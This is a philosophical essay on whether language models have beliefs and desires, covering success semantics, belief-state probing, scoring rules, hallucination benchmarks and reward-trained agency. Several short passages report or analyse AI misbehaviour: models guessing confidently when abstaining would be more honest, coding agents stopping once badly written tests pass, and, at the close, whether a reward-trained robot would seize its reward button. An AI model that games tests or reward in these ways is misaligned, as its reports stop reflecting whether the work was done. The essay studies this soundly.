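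Success semantics usually favours reading a representation as being about an object in the world rather than the stimulus that object produces. A toad that snaps at something gets a meal if the thing is food, but gains nothing from a dark pellet. For a language model trained to predict text, the same rule favours reading its representations as being about the words rather than the things they describe, because its loss depends only on the words.

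Goldstein and Levinstein defend far content for language models on other grounds. Answering the objection that a text-only system has no causal contact with cats, they point out that cats cause text about cats, and the text causes the model's states. A barometer has even less direct contact with the coming storm it represents. It neither causes the storm nor responds to it; falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. These examples show that a state can be about something distant, but not that a model's state is about the cat rather than the text in between.

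A finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, helps their case more. They report that the same core internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate circuitry handles the wording at the end. So the near content can't be about particular English words and would have to be something like "what people say about cats in any language". "Cats" then begins to look like the simpler description. This is a fair argument for far content, but it appeals to what best explains the model's states, as Stalnaker's account appeals to what causes beliefs. The success of the model's forecasts still depends only on what people write.

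### Predictors and the hidden causes of text

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied how far predictors track the process that generates a text. They used text from hidden Markov models, so they knew exactly what had produced it. A hidden Markov model is a simple machine that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. One of these machines repeats a cycle of three steps, emitting 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who sees only the digits has to work out where in the cycle the machine is.

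A list of probabilities for the hidden states, η, sums up what the observer can know. After each symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the new list:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the machine emits x and moves from the first state to the second. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the position and sees 0 and then 1. Only one position fits, so the random digit must come next. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, two positions are possible, and they are equally likely. In both cases the next digit has an even chance of being 0 or 1, but the observer who saw 01 also knows that the one after it will be 0.

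Researchers call the list η a "belief state", but this technical name doesn't settle whether it is a belief. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of two other machines and looked for η in the activations. The first machine's possible lists form a fractal when plotted, and they found the same fractal in the activations. The second machine emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its lists imply the same forecast for the next digit, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its internal states matched distances between the correct lists with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-digit forecasts. (R² measures how much of the variation in one quantity another accounts for, and 1 is perfect.) The extra detail is worth keeping because it can affect forecasts several steps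 later.

More recent experiments use larger models and more natural text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered η with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing a model's internal η over the last ten letters with the η from a different history shifted its predictions to fit that history, while random replacements had no such effect. But η contains the next-letter forecast, so changing one usually changes the other. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of η influences predictions further ahead.

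Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one language model write 400,000 short documents while software pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The direction changed occasionally, always to a neighbour on a ring. A small model trained from scratch on the documents tracked the hidden direction, which a probe could identify 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing and 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing process. There is less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for such structures and found one candidate that both prediction and intervention supported.

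These results count strongly against the idea that a predictor only registers which words tend to follow which. They give less support to the idea that it has far content. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden machines can produce exactly the same sequences, so no amount of text could show which one produced it. On their account, a perfect predictor only has to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) similarly describes the requirement as a probability distribution over the entire future of possible token sequences. Success in prediction can therefore fix content about all the words that may follow, but only about words. Jerpelea's experiment adds a complication, because the hidden cause was a push inside the writer that the documents didn't describe. A predictor can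 track who is writing and in what mood without tracking whether the writer is right.

### A map of the world from text alone

The case for far content is stronger with real places, because text is about them. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed nearly 90,000 place names to base versions of Meta's open Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. Probes also predicted the year a historical figure died, with an R² of 0.84.

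A probe may build a map that the model lacks. For instance, if the model stored only which country each place was in, a probe could learn each country's position and look accurate. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out whole countries from the probe's training. The probe did worse on these countries but still far better than chance, and it tended to get their relative positions right, though not their exact ones.

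Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, because a state may correlate with location without representing it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, has since found that short sequences of letters in a place's name alone predict its location with an R² of 0.61 for the world, since names sound different in different regions. The model's activations still accounted for 63 to 77 per cent of what spelling left unexplained. For New York, spelling alone reached 0.33, so the original result there is no evidence of a city map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a much more accurate map of Manhattan, with an R² of 0.99 for street intersections the probe hadn't seen, but doesn't show that the transformer uses this layout.

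The world map is real, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain it by tracing the shape of such maps to statistical patterns in language. The paper proves this link for simple word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and supports it with experiments on larger models.

Suppose that nearly everyone who writes about a certain village puts it on the wrong side of a mountain range, and a model's internal map does too. The model has made a mistake if the map is about the Earth, but not if it is about what people write. A probe can't show which reading is right, because it shows what the activations encode, and the two readings disagree only about what counts as an error. The training loss, however, would penalise the model for moving the village to its true position, which a geographer would count as a correction.

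### Does predicting a finished text count as acting?

We have granted that assigning probabilities is an act. But one could reasonably object that a guess about a finished text changes nothing, unlike Ruth's walk, which gets her across the river.

An action need not change the thing it is about, though. A bet on a horse doesn't affect the race, but it can still succeed by winning the bettor money. The nearest equivalent in training is that a forecast affects how the program adjusts the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this process with natural selection, in which useful traits persist, and argue that it gives internal states a function. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a chosen direction. Their argument may be enough for theories that define content by function. But success semantics requires an action that gets an agent something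 it wants, and a weight adjustment is a poor candidate for that. A bad forecast usually leads to a larger adjustment than a good one, and neither adjustment gives the model anything it could use.

When the model generates text, its output does have effects, but there is no separate text for its predictions to match or miss. Software picks each word according to the model's own probabilities. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, "Canberra" will follow nine times out of ten because the model gave it that probability. In training, the model's state could be interpreted as representing that a certain word comes next. During generation, the system makes that word come next, so the state looks more like an intention than a belief.

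Shanahan's view of belief starts from the model's passivity. In the 2022 essay, he argued that a bare model doesn't really know that Burundi is south of Rwanda. At most it knows that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow certain other words, and confusing the two is a category mistake. He allowed that a model stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but wrote that its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of what it predicts. Levinstein and Herrmann dispute this last claim, and I think they are right. Mechanisms that serve prediction can respond to differences between true and false statements wherever those differences affect the text.

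His later position doesn't depend on that step. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that he ever meant to reduce chatbots to next-word prediction, and presents his argument as one about the proper use of words. He argues that we ordinarily use "belief" for creatures that act and find things out, and that applying it to a "completely passive" system stretches the word too far. The word needs fewer caveats for a simple chatbot than for the bare model, because the chatbot at least does something, and fewer still for systems that process images, use tools or control a robot. His example is a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can go and look, then change what they say, but a simple chatbot can't.

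Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person whose whole life consisted of exchanging text could still have beliefs and desires. They also respond to the philosopher Grace Helton's related requirement that a believer be able to change its mind in response to evidence. They argue that a model can do this within a conversation, even though its weights are frozen. If a user writes that the pot is full, the chatbot will usually take this into account in its next answers. It will do so just as readily if the pot is empty and the user is lying, and without a camera or other tools it has no way to check.

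## Does a loss that rewards accurate probabilities make them beliefs?

The chatbot's inability to check the pot matters most if a belief has to contribute to successful action. Some philosophers hold instead that a belief's function is to be accurate, whether or not anyone ever uses it. They measure accuracy with penalties from the same family as the loss used to train language models. If they are right, it may not matter whether a prediction counts as an action.

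### The training loss is a scoring rule

Weather forecasters have long faced the problem of how to grade a probability. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance isn't simply wrong if the day stays dry. A scoring rule penalises each forecast according to the probability she gave and what happened, and over many days the penalties measure how good her forecasts are.

Some obvious rules for scoring forecasts reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is 1 minus the probability she gave to what happened. If she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.42. If she says rain is certain, her expected penalty falls to 0.30. Under a proper scoring rule, she can expect the lowest penalty by reporting the probabilities she actually has.

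The cross-entropy loss is a proper rule, which statisticians call the logarithmic rule. To see why it is proper, let q be the frequencies with which different tokens follow a certain kind of passage, and p the model's forecast. The average penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i}_{\text{entropy of the source}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\text{divergence of } p \text{ from } q}$$

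The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no forecast can reduce it. The divergence measures the extra cost of a forecast that differs from the frequencies. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x, and so:

$$\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) \;\le\; 1 - 1 \;=\; 0$$

The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence. It equals zero only when p and q are the same, so the best forecast matches the frequencies.

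Suppose that in a corpus "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" 70 per cent of the time and by "Sydney" 30 per cent of the time. The penalties below are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Forecast for Canberra and Sydney | Penalty when "Canberra" follows | Penalty when "Sydney" follows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

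The bolder forecast has a slightly lower loss most of the time, but its loss on each "Sydney" is so large that its average loss is more than twice as high. That average is 1.39 nats, of which 0.61 is the entropy of the corpus and 0.78 is the divergence.

### Accuracy without action

Ramsey's 1926 paper gave a practical reason for keeping one's credences, or degrees of belief, in line with the laws of probability. Someone whose credences break those laws will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce offered a reason that had nothing to do with money or bets.

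Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, explain the argument using the Brier score, another proper rule. It adds up the squared distances between a person's credences c and the truth values v, where v is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_i (v_i - c_i)^2$$

Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. Whether or not it rains, her score is 0.52, and with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 it would have been 0.50. She could therefore have been certain of being more accurate without learning anything about the weather. Joyce proved that any credences that break the laws of probability have this defect.

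Richard Pettigrew built a wider theory on this idea in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016). He treats accuracy as the only fundamental virtue of a credence and derives other rules from it, including the rule for revising credences in light of evidence. Philosophers call this approach accuracy-first epistemology.

Judging credences by their accuracy doesn't require any reference to desires or actions. On this view, an astronomer's credence about a galaxy that no one will ever visit is better the more accurate it is. The approach also handles partial belief easily, whereas Papineau had to restrict success semantics to full belief.

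Pretraining seems to fit this account very well. A base model has had trillions of its probabilities scored, all under a proper scoring rule, while few human forecasters have had even a thousand scored. One could argue that the model's probabilities are therefore credences, because training shaped them to be accurate.

### Which propositions does the loss score?

However, the loss scores forecasts of tokens. A credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia is accurate if it is close to 1, because Canberra is the capital. If we treat the two forecasts in the table as credences about the capital, their ranking reverses. The forecast of 0.99 gets a logarithmic penalty of 0.01, and 0.70 gets 0.36. Training on this corpus would move a model from the more accurate credence to the less accurate one.

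A geographer asked to forecast the next word in this corpus, as the model is, should say 70 per cent, even though she has no doubt about the capital. Her forecast doesn't show what she thinks about Australia, and the model's 0.70 need not reflect any doubt about it either.

The loss doesn't establish that the model has credences even about text. One could claim that it does, since "the next token is 'Canberra'" is a proposition, and this would agree with what success semantics implies about a pure predictor. But a simple program could compile a table of counts recording that "Canberra" followed 70 times and "Sydney" 30 times. Used as a forecast, the table gets an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible, yet nobody would say that it is 70 per cent confident of anything.

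The usual definition of a proper rule assumes a forecaster who already has probabilities and must decide whether to report them honestly. For the weather forecaster, q in the formula can stand for her credences, and the rule gives her a reason to report them. The same formula applies in pretraining, but there q stands for frequencies in the text, and the model has no earlier credences to report.

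Joyce and Pettigrew ask which credences are good, and assume that a person has credences in particular propositions. Their work is therefore compatible with denying that a loss that rewards accurate probabilities makes them beliefs. Anyone can write lottery numbers beside a list of sentences and calculate a Brier score for them. The score would show how good the numbers would be as credences, but even a good score would be a coincidence and wouldn't make them anyone's credences.

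Unlike a table of counts, a language model makes good forecasts for passages that no one has written before, and its internal states can track the hidden process behind a text. Those facts may well support the claim that it has something like beliefs. But they concern how the model arrives at its forecasts, and they would matter just as much if engineers had trained it with an improper scoring rule.

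### Reading credences from token probabilities

Even if token probabilities are not themselves credences in facts about the world, they might be evidence of such credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate one from the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more". Call the total as(p), for assent. Do the same for ways of disagreeing, and call that total ds(p), for dissent. The model's credence in p is then:

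$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model assigns probability 0.54 to agreeing that Canberra is the capital of Australia, 0.06 to disagreeing, and the remaining 0.40 to replies such as "Why do you ask?", its credence is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. Dividing by the total for agreeing and disagreeing keeps evasive or irrelevant replies from counting as doubt.

The formula gives a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues don't think the number always measures belief. A false belief is defective, whereas a base model's states are defective only if they lead to bad forecasts of the training text. They conclude that base models generally lack beliefs, even if they represent the world. A base model trained on contradictory text might have a credence above 0.5 in both p and its negation, and on their view it wouldn't break any rule that applies to it. Joyce's argument applies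 only to a model that aims at truth, and Hofweber and colleagues think some kinds of further training can give a model that aim.

They also think that pretraining could supply it, but only if the developers chose the training text because it was true, not if the text was true by accident. This has an odd consequence if two companies train identical networks on the same reliable encyclopedias, one because they are reliable and the other because they are free. The finished models could have the same weights and give the same answers, yet only the first would be a candidate for having beliefs, whereas success semantics treats the two alike. Functions do sometimes depend on people's purposes, as when someone uses a stone as a doorstop. But Hofweber and colleagues are interested in belief partly because it helps to predict and explain behaviour, and here the supposed difference in belief would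 explain no difference in what the models do.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more doubtful about measurement. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally, as a claim about internal states that help cause behaviour. They find it plausible that such states exist, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods of measuring them may give the wrong values.

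The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. But software picks each token of the reply by a weighted lottery, so the same model may report 75 per cent on one occasion and 90 per cent on the next. Another method is to put the question itself many times and count the answers. The count depends partly on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the lottery. In terms of the probabilities p at a temperature of 1, the probabilities at temperature T are:

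$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A model that gives "Canberra" 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.30 will answer "Canberra" about 84 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and about 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. Temperature is a setting outside the model, so changing it leaves the weights the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the frequencies would reflect the model's confidence.

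The third method is to read the probabilities directly. Here they consider a rule of the same form as the one Hofweber and colleagues propose, but reject it because it ignores answers like "probably" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the question just as "yes" and "no" do. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers on purpose. They want to check whether a model that says "I am certain" really has a high credence, and they couldn't if the phrase helped to determine the credence.

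That is a reasonable defence for "I am certain", but the rule can still give badly wrong results. Suppose a model puts 0.90 on "I doubt it", 0.06 on "yes" and 0.04 on "no". The formula gives it a credence of 0.6, so a model that nearly always expresses doubt is classed as mildly confident. Counting the hedges would avoid this, but it requires combining the strength of each word with its probability. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, say, a 70 per cent chance of "yes" with a 12 per cent chance of "probably".

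Rewording a question can also change a model's probability of agreeing. The model might give one probability when asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and another when asked whether it is *true* that he did. Averaging over many wordings would produce a steadier number, but for a base model, that number might only reflect how people tend to answer such questions in writing. A link to the model's other behaviour, above all to its choices, would make the number a measure of credence.

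### Why good forecasts lead to false statements

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an 80 per cent probability happen 80 per cent of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration about tokens, because if the tokens a model gives a 70 per cent probability turn up 80 per cent of the time, raising those probabilities would lower the loss.

A loss that rewards accurate probabilities for the next word sometimes also makes a model calibrated about facts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, and that further training made it less so. When text contains exam questions with their answers, the letter after each question is usually correct, so a good forecast of the letter is also a good estimate of the truth. In few other kinds of text does the next word track the truth so closely. Calibrated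 answers are also weak evidence that a model has credences, because it could produce them by imitating a calibrated person, as Stephanie Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

Calibration about tokens can even make false statements unavoidable. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), where a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model generates. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts.

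Suppose that a fifth of the facts of this kind in the training text appear there exactly once. The share of observations that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new, by a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. So about a fifth of the facts of this kind in further text from the same source will be absent from the training text. A calibrated model will give about a fifth of its probability to new statements of this kind. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all the new statements it generates will be false. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala noted that further training can reduce hallucination, though it may make the model less calibrated.

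Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to answering questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They showed that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that often fails to tell them apart must also generate some invalid ones. In their example, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

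The loss does little to train a base model to express ignorance. Suppose the model is predicting the date of birth in an obituary and has no information about it. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is 5.90 nats. If it puts 0.9 on "an unknown date" and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the 365 dates, its loss rises to 8.20 nats, because the writer knew the date and wrote it down.

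When the same model generates an obituary, it gives all 365 dates equal probability, the software picks one at random, and the text states it without qualification. If the model's probabilities were credences about the birthday, it would have made a claim in which its credence was less than 0.003. A base model's false statement is therefore poor evidence that the model has a false belief.

One might expect further training to remove the problem, since a chat model can answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than silence. Developers who want high scores will tend to produce models that guess. The paper suggests telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence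 is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Someone with a probability p of being right then expects to gain:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses three points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure does better to abstain.

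### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a benchmark that penalises mistakes and not abstentions. When it introduced the test, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models it tried were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, takes off one point for each mistake, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. It also reports a hallucination rate:

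$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate leaves out correct answers and is meant to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. It varies widely among leading chat models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates for two newer OpenAI models, 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are for the models' maximum effort setting.

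These rates are not shares of all answers. Claude Opus 5.5's rate and overall score together imply that it got about 65 per cent of the questions right and 17 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 per cent right and about 5 per cent wrong.

A wrong answer isn't always a guess. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers a hundred questions and is 80 per cent sure of each answer. On average, it will get 80 right and 20 wrong, and because it never abstained, its hallucination rate is 100 per cent. Yet answering was the right policy under a confidence threshold of 0.5. A model that had no idea about 20 of the questions and made up answers to them would have the same hallucination rate.

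The range from 4 to 59 per cent does show how little the pretraining loss determines how a model handles ignorance. All these models began by learning to predict tokens, so the differences probably come mostly from later training. Gemini 4 Argon, the most cautious of them, got 48 per cent of the questions right and about 2 per cent wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. To be right so often when it gives a full answer, it must have some internal state that tracks whether its answer is likely to be correct and helps determine whether it answers. That state has a better claim to be a credence than any token probability does, because it affects a choice.

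## Does a language model have desires for its beliefs to serve?

A state can affect a choice without serving any desire. For example, the position of a railway switch determines which track a train takes, but the switch has no desires. Success semantics defines a belief by the desires it helps to fulfil, so a system without desires has no beliefs in the theory's sense, even if its states carry a lot of information.

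It also matters which desires the system has. Suppose a model has an internal state that leads it to recommend cool water for burns. If the model wants to predict text, the state is about what people write. If it wants a good mark from whoever grades its answers, the state is about what the grader accepts. The state is about burns only if the model wants something like the burn to heal.

### Whyte's test on a base model

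For Whyte, success ends a basic desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to the success. Suppose a base model in training gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is", and "Canberra" does come next. If the model has a basic desire to predict well, some state inside it caused the prediction and should subside once the prediction proves correct.

Nothing in a base model's workings seems to fit this description. The training program, not the network, compares the forecast with the text. The model processes "Canberra" at the next position, and its activations there may differ from those a surprising word would have caused. But it then forecasts the following token just as it would have after a failure, and a run of good forecasts doesn't make it forecast less in the way that eating makes an animal less hungry.

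Gradient descent does reinforce something, though not in the way Whyte had in mind. For each token i, the network computes a score zᵢ, which it converts into the probability pᵢ. The slope of the loss L with respect to that score is:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. Suppose the next token was "Canberra". If the model gave it a probability of 0.9, training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.1. If the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the strength is 0.99. Training therefore changes the score most when the forecast was worst, whereas on Whyte's account satisfaction strengthens behaviour.

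A finished model also fails the reinforcement clause because its weights are frozen, but this seems less serious. A person who could no longer form new habits would still get hungry, and that hunger would still be a desire for food.

One could reply that many human desires never end, such as the wish for one's children to be safe. But on Whyte's account, these desires get their content through beliefs, which get theirs from basic desires. A system with no basic desires would therefore have no source of content for its beliefs or its other desires.

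### Desires for sensations

Whyte's test has trouble even with people. If someone slips cherries into a shopper's bag unseen, the shopper has the cherries he wanted, but his desire doesn't go away, because it responds to what he believes he has. Shojaeenejad's repair avoids this problem by starting from desires for sensations. In its developed form, it starts from "sensory inclinations", such as those involved in itches, hunger and thirst. Each is directed at an internal state of the creature, such as the experience of drinking, which ends the inclination and reinforces whatever led to that state. A vole or a baby can have such an inclination without any belief about whether it has got what it wanted.

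This view doesn't exclude machines, because it depends on a state's causes and effects, not on what the state is made of. A robot could have a state that begins when its battery runs low, sends it looking for a charger, stops when the charge recovers, and makes it more likely to look in the same places next time. That state would be close to an inclination towards a charged battery, though anyone who thinks only experiences can play this role would ask whether the robot has any.

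A base model has nothing that corresponds to the battery. The loss is a number in the training program, and the network doesn't receive it as an input. The same is usually true of the reward in later training. Engineers could feed each score back to a model while it was still learning, but even then its first representations might not be about the outside world. Suppose a computer sends sensations to a brain in a vat and preserves every link between what the brain does and what it feels. On the view that starts from sensations, whether the brain's simplest representations are right depends on the computer program. Likewise, if a model received its scores through a stream of text, its first representations would be about whatever in the stream made the scores rise.

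### Predictors, characters and the chat game

Even without a basic desire, a model might have some goal that makes sense of its behaviour. Prediction is the obvious candidate for a base model, but a model that wanted its forecasts to come true could easily arrange this when generating text, by repeating one word. Pretraining doesn't favour this, because the model's forecasts had no effect on the training text. A base model that matches its training text will, at a temperature of 1, write text about as hard to predict as the original. Training has shaped the model to forecast well, which is different from the model trying to forecast well.

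The text is full of characters with desires. Suppose a base model continues a story about a thirsty traveller who searches for a well, drinks, and stops searching. Her success does seem to end something in the model, since the words "she drank" change whatever state led it to write about searching. But any water in the well is there because the model wrote it into the story. The same model also writes the lines of the innkeeper who is trying to cheat her, and it has no stake in which of them succeeds.

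The case is different when software carries out what a character writes. The assistant in a chat model is also a character, though training has made it far more stable than the traveller. If it writes a command to delete a file, the software deletes the file, so any desires the assistant has can be satisfied or frustrated in the world.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, attributes exactly one desire to such an assistant. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour much better than the alternatives do. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, whether he was in Rome on his wedding day, and where a fan should go to see the town where he married. The answers all fitted the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, so ChatGPT has that belief by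 Dennett's standard.

But Frankish sees no reason to think that ChatGPT wants to inform anyone. People want to communicate because they are social creatures with needs, and a chatbot has no needs. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves make sense if we assume only that it wants to play chess. The chatbot, he says, wants to play the "chat game", in which the player receives text from an unknown source and must reply in a way that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He also considers the goal of predicting the next word, but to forecast ChatGPT's answers from that goal, we would have to attribute to it a mass of detailed beliefs about word sequences, which would be no easier than working from its design.

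Frankish considers an objection to his own view, that a player of the chat game may have beliefs only about sentences, such as the belief that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" makes a good move. He suspects that this description and his own predict the same behaviour and so differ only in wording. Under success semantics they differ in substance, because a false sentence might still be a good move. Frankish's rule is that replies should be truthful or well-evidenced. If a move has to be true to succeed, then ChatGPT's belief is about Balzac. If good evidence is enough, a reply based on a respected but mistaken biography also succeeds, and the belief is only about what the evidence supports. Nobody gave ChatGPT explicit rules for the game, so which standard applies depends on what its training rewarded.

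The argument for a single desire is also weaker than it was in 2024. Frankish attributes more desires to people because their talk is part of a much wider pattern of action. Models now edit files, search the web and make purchases, so his test may justify attributing more desires to them too.

### Goals given in a prompt

Most of the goals that an assistant pursues come from its instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein, who argued that models represent the world, are less sure that models have stable enough dispositions to act on such goals. Some of their evidence comes from economic games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after it had played the responder. GPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it tended to ask for less as a responder after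 it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can plan around other players. It is weak evidence of desire, though, because people have written a lot about such games and a model might reproduce how people behave in them.

They find coding agents more striking. These systems break a large task into smaller ones, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes things about the code and wants to do what the user asked.

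On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user sets the agent's goals and that each session starts afresh. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. An agent's behaviour comes from pretraining, later training, and instructions from the developer and the user, and these may never give it a single set of goals.

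The objection that the goals come from someone else has little force under success semantics. A plumber fixes a tap because a customer asked, and while he is working he wants it to stop dripping. It matters more whether the instruction produces a state that lasts through setbacks and combines with whatever the agent finds out.

Prompts may even supply the variety of goals that OLIVAW, the Othello program, lacked. Suppose a coding agent is in a state we would ordinarily call the belief that the fault is in line 40. One user wants the fault repaired, another wants a hint for a student that doesn't give the answer away, and a third wants a test that will catch the fault if it returns. If the same state guides the agent in all three tasks, it has a much more exact content than any state that serves a single goal.

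A coding agent also comes closer to passing Whyte's test than a base model does. It usually stops working when the tests pass, and outcome training has reinforced the kinds of attempts that passed them. But if the tests are badly written, both can happen even when the program doesn't do its job.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently. One reply is that each session creates a new agent, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent is writing. Each agent would then have few desires of its own. But the principle for belief covers every desire that a type of state could serve, and all the sessions run on the same weights.

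The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that what the model says differs from what it believes. Such a goal could explain almost any answer after the fact. For those explanations to count as evidence, the hypothesis would have to predict which answers a model will give to which users.

Research is divided on whether language models have coherent goals and preferences. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that agents built on language models inherit the models' unpredictability, even with external memory and tools, and that it is a mistake to assume they can sustain coherent goals. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and found that larger models' choices came closer to fitting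 a single ranking. We would expect a consistent ranking from a system with stable desires, but also from one that plays a single character consistently when people ask it questions. The ranking would be better evidence of desires if it also predicted what the model does when it has tools and a task.

### What reward does to a policy

Reinforcement learning seems the most likely source of desires that a model has in every session. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that it produces agents, while supervised learning, in which a system learns to match given answers, doesn't. Both kinds of system learn to give different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But a system trained by reinforcement also learns to use the effects of its outputs on its later inputs to do well over a whole episode, whereas supervised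 learning only improves the response to each input separately.

Pretraining is supervised in this sense. In outcome training, the model runs a search partly because of what it can do with the results, and the reward depends on how the whole attempt turns out. By Butlin's standard, a base model is therefore not an agent, but a model with enough outcome training is, although what it wants remains an open question.

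Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't assume a model trained with reward wants reward. He pointed out that reward is a signal the training program uses to change a policy, making whatever produced the reward more likely. Suppose a trainer presses a button to give a robot reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendencies to spot rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never reinforced thoughts about it. The robot might even avoid the button, since pressing it could turn the robot into one that no longer clears up rubbish.

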